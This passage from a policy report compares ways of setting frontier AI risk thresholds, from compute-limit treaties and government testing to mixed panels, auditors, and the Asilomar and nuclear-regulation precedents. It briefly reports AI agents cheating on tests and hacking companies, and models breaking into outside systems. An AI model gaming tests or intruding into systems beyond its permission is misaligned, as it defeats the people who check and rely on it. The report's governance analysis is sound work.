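Version 2.0 of China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2025), from a national standards committee, warns about weapons and loss of control and calls for grading risks, but it sets no capability threshold that testers could apply directly. The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), a voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI, is more detailed. It uses red lines for intolerable outcomes and "yellow lines" as early warnings, similar to Google DeepMind's policy.

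China does have numerical tests for what chatbots say. Its rules require companies to check thousands of questions and answers, and under a 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse. The forbidden subjects are mainly political and social, so a chatbot could pass and still be very good at breaking into networks. But the standard shows that a government can set a numerical pass mark if it wants to.

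### A treaty based on computing

The most exact international proposal limits the amount of computation used in training, rather than capabilities. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The EU's and California's thresholds are both higher than the proposed limit of 10²⁴.

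The United States and China would lead the agreement, and they don't trust each other, so the researchers chose a limit that each could verify. A capability test is possible only after a model exists, and it works only if the developer hands over the real model. Computing requires large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. Governments would register and monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so even 16 of them at full speed would need about two years to reach 10²⁴:

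10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds

Someone hiding a cluster just below the limit could therefore break the ban, but slowly.

More efficient training algorithms would weaken the limit, as they weaken any compute threshold. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, 10²⁴ operations would achieve after two years what takes 9 × 10²⁴ today. The draft therefore also bans research that would make training much more efficient. Such research is far harder to inspect than a warehouse of chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for these measures.

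### Which lines are specific enough to test

| Instrument | Who draws the line | Public? | What follows from crossing it | Could an outsider test for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | NSA director | No | Voluntary review of up to 30 days | No, because the benchmark is classified |
| CAISI agreements | Nobody | No line exists | Nothing automatic | No |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Legislators define catastrophe, developers set thresholds | Yes | Whatever the developer promised | Computing yes, most thresholds no |
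| EU AI Act | EU legislators | Yes | Duties to test, protect and report | Yes, with training records |
| EU code of practice | Developers | Partly | No further steps until the risk is acceptable | Depends on the developer |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposed) | Congress | Yes | Prohibition | Depends on how officials interpret the traits |
| Beijing red lines | Scientists | Yes | Nothing | Not without further definition |
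| Scher and colleagues' treaty (proposed) | Governments that join | Yes | Prohibition | Yes, with access to the chips |

Only the compute thresholds are both public and exact. An auditor with a developer's records could check in an afternoon whether a training run passed 10²⁵ operations, but this wouldn't show whether the model could help someone make a virus. The NSA's benchmark may contain a real capability threshold, with a pass mark and a fixed number of attempts, but no other government, smaller developer or independent scientist can use it.

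A legislature could set a public threshold, for example by requiring stronger safeguards for any model that completes a named simulated network in at least three of ten attempts, with 100 million tokens per attempt. But a test named in a statute would probably be obsolete before the statute applied. AISI's 32-step attack lost most of its value for testing the strongest models within months of the first completion, while New York's law takes effect more than a year after the governor first signed it. Legislators would therefore have to let an agency choose the test and replace it. From 1 January, New York's new office may be the first American regulator in a position to try this.

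## The arguments over who should be responsible

If New York's new office chooses a test and a pass mark, developers will probably object, correctly, that state officials know far less about the models than they do. Anyone who wants someone other than the developers to set thresholds needs to answer that objection.

### Developers

A developer can test a model months before outsiders see it, with access to its training records, versions without safeguards and help from the staff who built it. Developers can also change their rules quickly. Anthropic's policy went through five versions in just over six months of 2026, while New York's law will take more than a year to come into force.

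The most prominent defenders of self-policing are now in or close to the US government. Basu reports that President Trump praised the White House accord for its "tremendous self-policing", and that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said safety "is how trust is earned". Huang's remark suggests the market argument that customers will leave a company they don't trust. But customers mostly care about risks to themselves. For example, a hospital that is happy with a model may never learn that someone used the same model to attack a hospital abroad.

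The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is sympathetic but has reservations. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" but says it leaves other questions unanswered. His colleague Frazier (2026), in *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*, considers a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. He would limit new governance to clear market failures and to cases where regulatory uncertainty holds back important development. Economists usually count harm to bystanders as a market failure, so this limit could still allow rules on dangerous models.

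The main argument against letting developers decide is that they profit from lenient thresholds. They also don't bear the full cost of a disaster. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, its owners would lose at most $1 trillion and other people would bear the rest. Even a company that estimated the risk perfectly would therefore have reason to accept more of it than the public would.

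A company that sees a danger first may not act on it. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems.

Developers can also rewrite their thresholds. The Seoul commitments, as reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, allow a company's approach to "evolve" if the company publishes its reasons. Developers can fairly reply that thresholds have to change, since a test that was hard in April may be easy by December. That is a good reason for frequent revisions, but someone other than the developer could approve them.

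The accord relies partly on an independent committee of each company's board. OpenAI's board used its authority to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days. Although the board had not clearly acted over safety, some researchers who had co-written an influential 2023 paper on regulation wrote in Lawfare that the turmoil "highlighted the shortcomings of self-regulation". *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objects that the accord lets companies define the scope of their own oversight. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that self-regulation can work only if backed by binding enforcement or federal oversight.

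### Governments

Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds. Voters can remove a government that accepts too much risk on their behalf, but they can't remove a company's board.

Governments can also compel companies to meet safety standards. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sets out increasingly strict ways to do this. A regulator could publicly name companies that break the standards, fine them, or bar them from the market. The strictest measure would require a licence to release a frontier model widely, and perhaps to develop one. The researchers would reserve licensing for the most dangerous activities. They considered self-regulation a useful first step but probably insufficient. The contributors included staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not every contributor endorsed every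 claim.

State legislators use recent events to make a similar case. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), the sponsors of three state laws call reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies a "warning shot".

Governments know things about possible attackers that developers don't. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a federal law, lists classified intelligence, weapons expertise, and secure computing among the government's advantages. But Khan (2026), in the Institute for Security and Technology's critical markup of the proposal, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to use these assets in AI tests don't yet exist in usable form. Without them, the agency that tests a model may not learn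 what another agency knows about who wants to misuse it.

Slowness is a serious objection to making governments responsible. Khan cites a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. Four years later, the government still hadn't settled what counts as a reportable incident. Anderljung and colleagues also warn that acting too early could lock in poor rules. Governments could address both problems by setting the limit on risk in law and letting a body that can change the tests quickly choose them.

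In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londoño (2026) argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and could threaten constitutionally protected expression. An administration could punish a developer for the developer's political views and cite safety as the reason. A legislature could make this harder by requiring written evidence, short time limits and a right of appeal.

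Secrecy weakens the government's claim to legitimacy, because voters can't judge decisions they can't see. In *Cato’s Londoño* (Cato Institute, 2026), Londoño asks how the public will know that models are safe when the White House publishes neither its criteria nor its results. He also asks whether a company that made a false safety claim could still be liable for damages once the government had approved its model. If approval protected the company, government testing might leave victims worse off than no testing.

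The last danger is regulatory capture, which Anderljung and colleagues think is more likely when officials know much less than the companies. Hiring people from the companies would help close that gap, but some of them will expect to go back. The researchers suggest waiting periods between regulatory and company jobs, rotating roles and independent expertise. These measures also make it harder to hire people whom developers pay far more.

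Even a government that avoided all these problems would control only the developers within its reach. Koonin (2026), of Stanford's Hoover Institution, considers domestic rules on AI use broadly feasible. He thinks regulating the development of frontier models around the world is much harder, partly because governments can't verify compliance as they could with earlier technologies that had both civilian and military uses.

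### A test the government can't enforce

OpenAI agrees that "democratic governments—not private companies acting alone" should set the rules. Once CAISI, the federal testing centre, has enough staff and expertise, OpenAI wants it to evaluate the most capable models before public release. Developers would have to take part and publish the findings and their response. But CAISI could only recommend changes, and the developer would decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

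Khan writes that "mandatory" here becomes closer to "advisory". Publishing the findings might embarrass a company, and victims could sue after a disaster, but neither would stop the release. The deadline makes this worse when the centre is busy. If CAISI could finish four evaluations a month and six models arrived at once, two could be released without a completed evaluation. Developers would therefore have a reason to submit their models at the same time.

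OpenAI's design prevents an underfunded agency from holding up useful models indefinitely and avoids giving one official control over what people may release. Khan accepts that this second aim is legitimate. She suggests giving the centre a short extension when it runs late, which would limit the delay without making release automatic.

OpenAI also wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress did this before CAISI had working tests, California's rules would disappear with nothing ready to replace them.

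Eight days after OpenAI published its proposal, Anthropic published a different one. According to Khan, it would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Two days later, the government used export controls to restrict Anthropic's newest models without any such process. OpenAI can cite the episode as a reason not to give officials a veto, and Anthropic can reply that officials already have one and that a law would at least set rules for using it.

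### Mixed panels

Members of a mixed panel know different things. A virologist may see that a test leaves out the hardest step, while a hospital manager may know that staff can't install repairs as quickly as a developer assumes. Anderljung and colleagues want standards to come from groups that include AI researchers, safety and ethics experts, academics and consumer representatives. People may also accept a limit more readily if someone like them helped to set it. This is consistent with the OECD survey, in which experts preferred panels.

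But agreement among so many people can be vague. Even the EU's code of practice, which was drafted with wide consultation, lets each company set its own thresholds. If a panel needs everyone's consent, its most reluctant member can hold out for a vague word such as "significant" and interpret it later. Voting solves that problem, and publishing the minority's reasons lets outsiders see what members disagreed about.

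It is also hard to hold a panel responsible. If a panel approved a model that helped someone start an epidemic, each of the panel's 20 members could say the others had agreed. One remedy is for the panel to advise and a named official to decide. The official would have to explain in writing any decision that departed from the advice. But the government would then be making the decision again, with the political risks that brings.

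### Scientists at Asilomar

Biologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some feared that a modified bacterium might escape and spread disease. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments. The following February, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how the work could resume.

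The scientists matched precautions to the estimated danger. Low-risk experiments needed ordinary laboratory care, while riskier ones needed sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They agreed to postpone the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into guidelines for the research it funded, and relaxed them over the following years as evidence of safety accumulated.

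The scientists acted before anyone was hurt, accepted limits on their own work, and made rules that were easy to revise. But they had little outside input and left biological weapons off the agenda.

In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the recombinant DNA research planned at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of ordinary residents to study it. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the work go ahead with safeguards beyond those the NIH required. The residents had learned enough about a technical subject to reach a specific decision, which is some evidence against excluding the public from a panel on dangerous AI capabilities.

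Asilomar is a weak precedent for letting AI developers regulate themselves. Most of the scientists there worked at universities and relied on public grants, so the NIH could punish a laboratory by cutting off its funding. The biotechnology industry barely existed then. Frontier developers have investors, paying customers and rivals, and no grant agency can restrain them. The biologists could also describe their methods openly, while AI developers keep theirs secret. Asilomar does show that experts can propose sensible precautions under uncertainty, especially when somebody else can enforce them.

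### The nuclear regulator's numbers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took on how much risk the public should bear, a question Asilomar had mostly avoided. After the accident at the Three Mile Island power plant in 1979, critics pressed the NRC to say how safe was safe enough. It held workshops, published draft safety goals for comment in 1982, began trying out a revised version in 1983 and adopted the goals in 1986.

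One goal limits the risk of sudden death for people living near a plant. An accident at the plant should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying in all other accidents. In the 1980s that other risk was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the limit was:

0.001 × 5/10,000 = 1 in 2 million a year

A similar goal covers deaths from cancer. These limits are too remote from daily operations to guide engineers, so the regulator also uses a simpler limit, which is that the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core should stay below about 1 in 10,000 a year. This turns a limit on harm into something specialists can estimate more easily, as a capability threshold could in AI.

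The NRC was right to state its tolerance in public, compare it with risks people already faced and test it before adopting it. It was also right not to rely too heavily on uncertain estimates. Koessler and colleagues explain that the regulator uses the goals to judge whether plants in general need new safety measures, and they recommend a similarly indirect role for risk thresholds in AI.

The comparison also fails because engineers can estimate how often a pump or valve breaks, and because a reactor design stays in use for decades. The whole process took seven years from the accident, and AI changes a lot in that time. Seven years before late 2026, OpenAI's best language model was GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent page.

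The NRC also left sabotage out of its goals because it had no good way to measure the risk. Asilomar and the nuclear goals both dealt with accidents and set aside deliberate attackers, who are the main concern behind the biological and cyber thresholds for AI. An attacker looks for the weakest safeguard and tries again after failing, so analysts can't estimate the chance of an attack from failure rates, as they can for a broken valve. The precedents fit better for AI systems that cause harm without anyone intending it, though a capable model might also search for weaknesses.

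### Auditors

Whoever sets a threshold needs to know whether companies respect it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors examine confidential records, interview staff and check companies' safety claims. They argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework". The audits would cover the whole company, including models that only its staff use.

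The researchers describe four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. The researchers recommend the second level, which gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's word, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the fourth level. The researchers say neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet, so a determined company could probably mislead its auditor for now.

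An audit also goes out of date. If a company changes a model's filters the week after a review, the findings may no longer apply. Brundage and colleagues want each report to state the conditions under which it is valid and to expire when those conditions change.

Auditors' financial dependence on the companies they check is a familiar weakness. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, about half of it for consulting, and approved accounts that proved badly misleading. In 2002 Congress created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, which would have government-approved standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that avoid this dependence. Several of these researchers work for organisations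 that assess AI systems and could gain from a market for AI audits, but their warning about payment runs against that interest.

Khan questions whether AI needs a private auditing industry. The United States has only about five frontier developers, so government staff could do the assessments, perhaps sooner and with fewer conflicts of interest. Private auditors make more sense when there are too many companies for officials to assess. Her argument depends on a capable government tester, and the federal centre had no permanent head in November. Using both government and private assessors would be slower and more expensive, but a failure at one would do less damage.

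No auditor can repair a vague threshold, so somebody still has to set a good one.

### Dividing the work

These proposals fit together if each party does the part it is best placed to do.

| Task | Who would do it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Measure what a model can do | Developers and public testing institutes | Institutes depend on developers for access |
| Set the tolerable risk | A legislature, or an agency it authorises | Delay and political pressure |
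| Verify tests and safeguards | Auditors | Dependence on whoever pays them |
| Choose and revise the tests | A standing panel | Developers know the most about the tests |

Suppose a legislature decided that no model's release should create more than a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a cyberattack costing over $1 billion. The panel might estimate that a model without extra safeguards reaches this level of risk once it completes a particular simulated attack in three of ten attempts. The developer and a public institute would each run the test. An auditor would check that the tested version was the one on sale and that the promised safeguards were working. When the simulation became too easy, the panel could replace it but could not change the 1-in-1,000 limit.

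The California report by Bommasani and colleagues supports this kind of flexibility. The researchers want policymakers to be able to replace the measure a threshold uses, as well as adjust the threshold's value. Their "trust but verify" approach draws on companies' expertise while checking their claims independently.

The weakest step is the panel's estimate that three completions in ten correspond to a 1-in-1,000 risk. If developers dominated the panel's discussion of that estimate, they could loosen the limit without changing the law. Khan makes the same point about automated AI research, where whoever designs the measure largely decides what counts as dangerous. Developers should therefore give evidence to the panel but not vote, and the panel should publish its reasoning. In biology, the panel might have to admit that it can't connect any test score to the limit. The legislature would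 need to say in advance whether models count as within the limit in that case.

### Who convenes, who pays and who decides

An industry body could convene such a panel fastest, since the Frontier Model Forum already brings the main American developers together, but those developers would be choosing who judges them. A president could create the panel by order, but the next president could abolish it. A legislature is slower but can give panel members fixed terms and protect them from dismissal. In the United States, the panel's binding decisions would probably need public notice, a comment period and stated reasons, which Khan notes are missing from OpenAI's proposal. These steps take time, so the panel would need a quick procedure for replacing an obsolete test.

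The cost is small by the industry's standards. Khan reports that a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its current budget. If five developers split that equally, each would pay $20 million, or 0.04% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in yearly sales. Congress could collect the money through a compulsory fee, as it does for the nuclear regulator, and use part of it to pay auditors whom the companies don't choose. A fee set by law is safer than a donation because a company can't withdraw it after an unwelcome finding. Money alone won't solve the shortage of experts, which Khan considers a tighter constraint than computing power.

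The rule for resolving a deadlock should be set before one happens. If a panel of twelve splits evenly on whether to tighten a threshold, keeping the old one favours whoever benefits from it. A named official could break the tie within 30 days by issuing a written decision that could be appealed in court. During those 30 days, a developer could continue to serve vetted users but should not publish the model's weights.

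No official can break a deadlock between countries. Governments could still share measurements and set different limits, so a cautious country and a more permissive one could both use the results of the same laboratory trial. This would work reasonably well for paid services, because a developer can withhold them from a country, but not for open weights.
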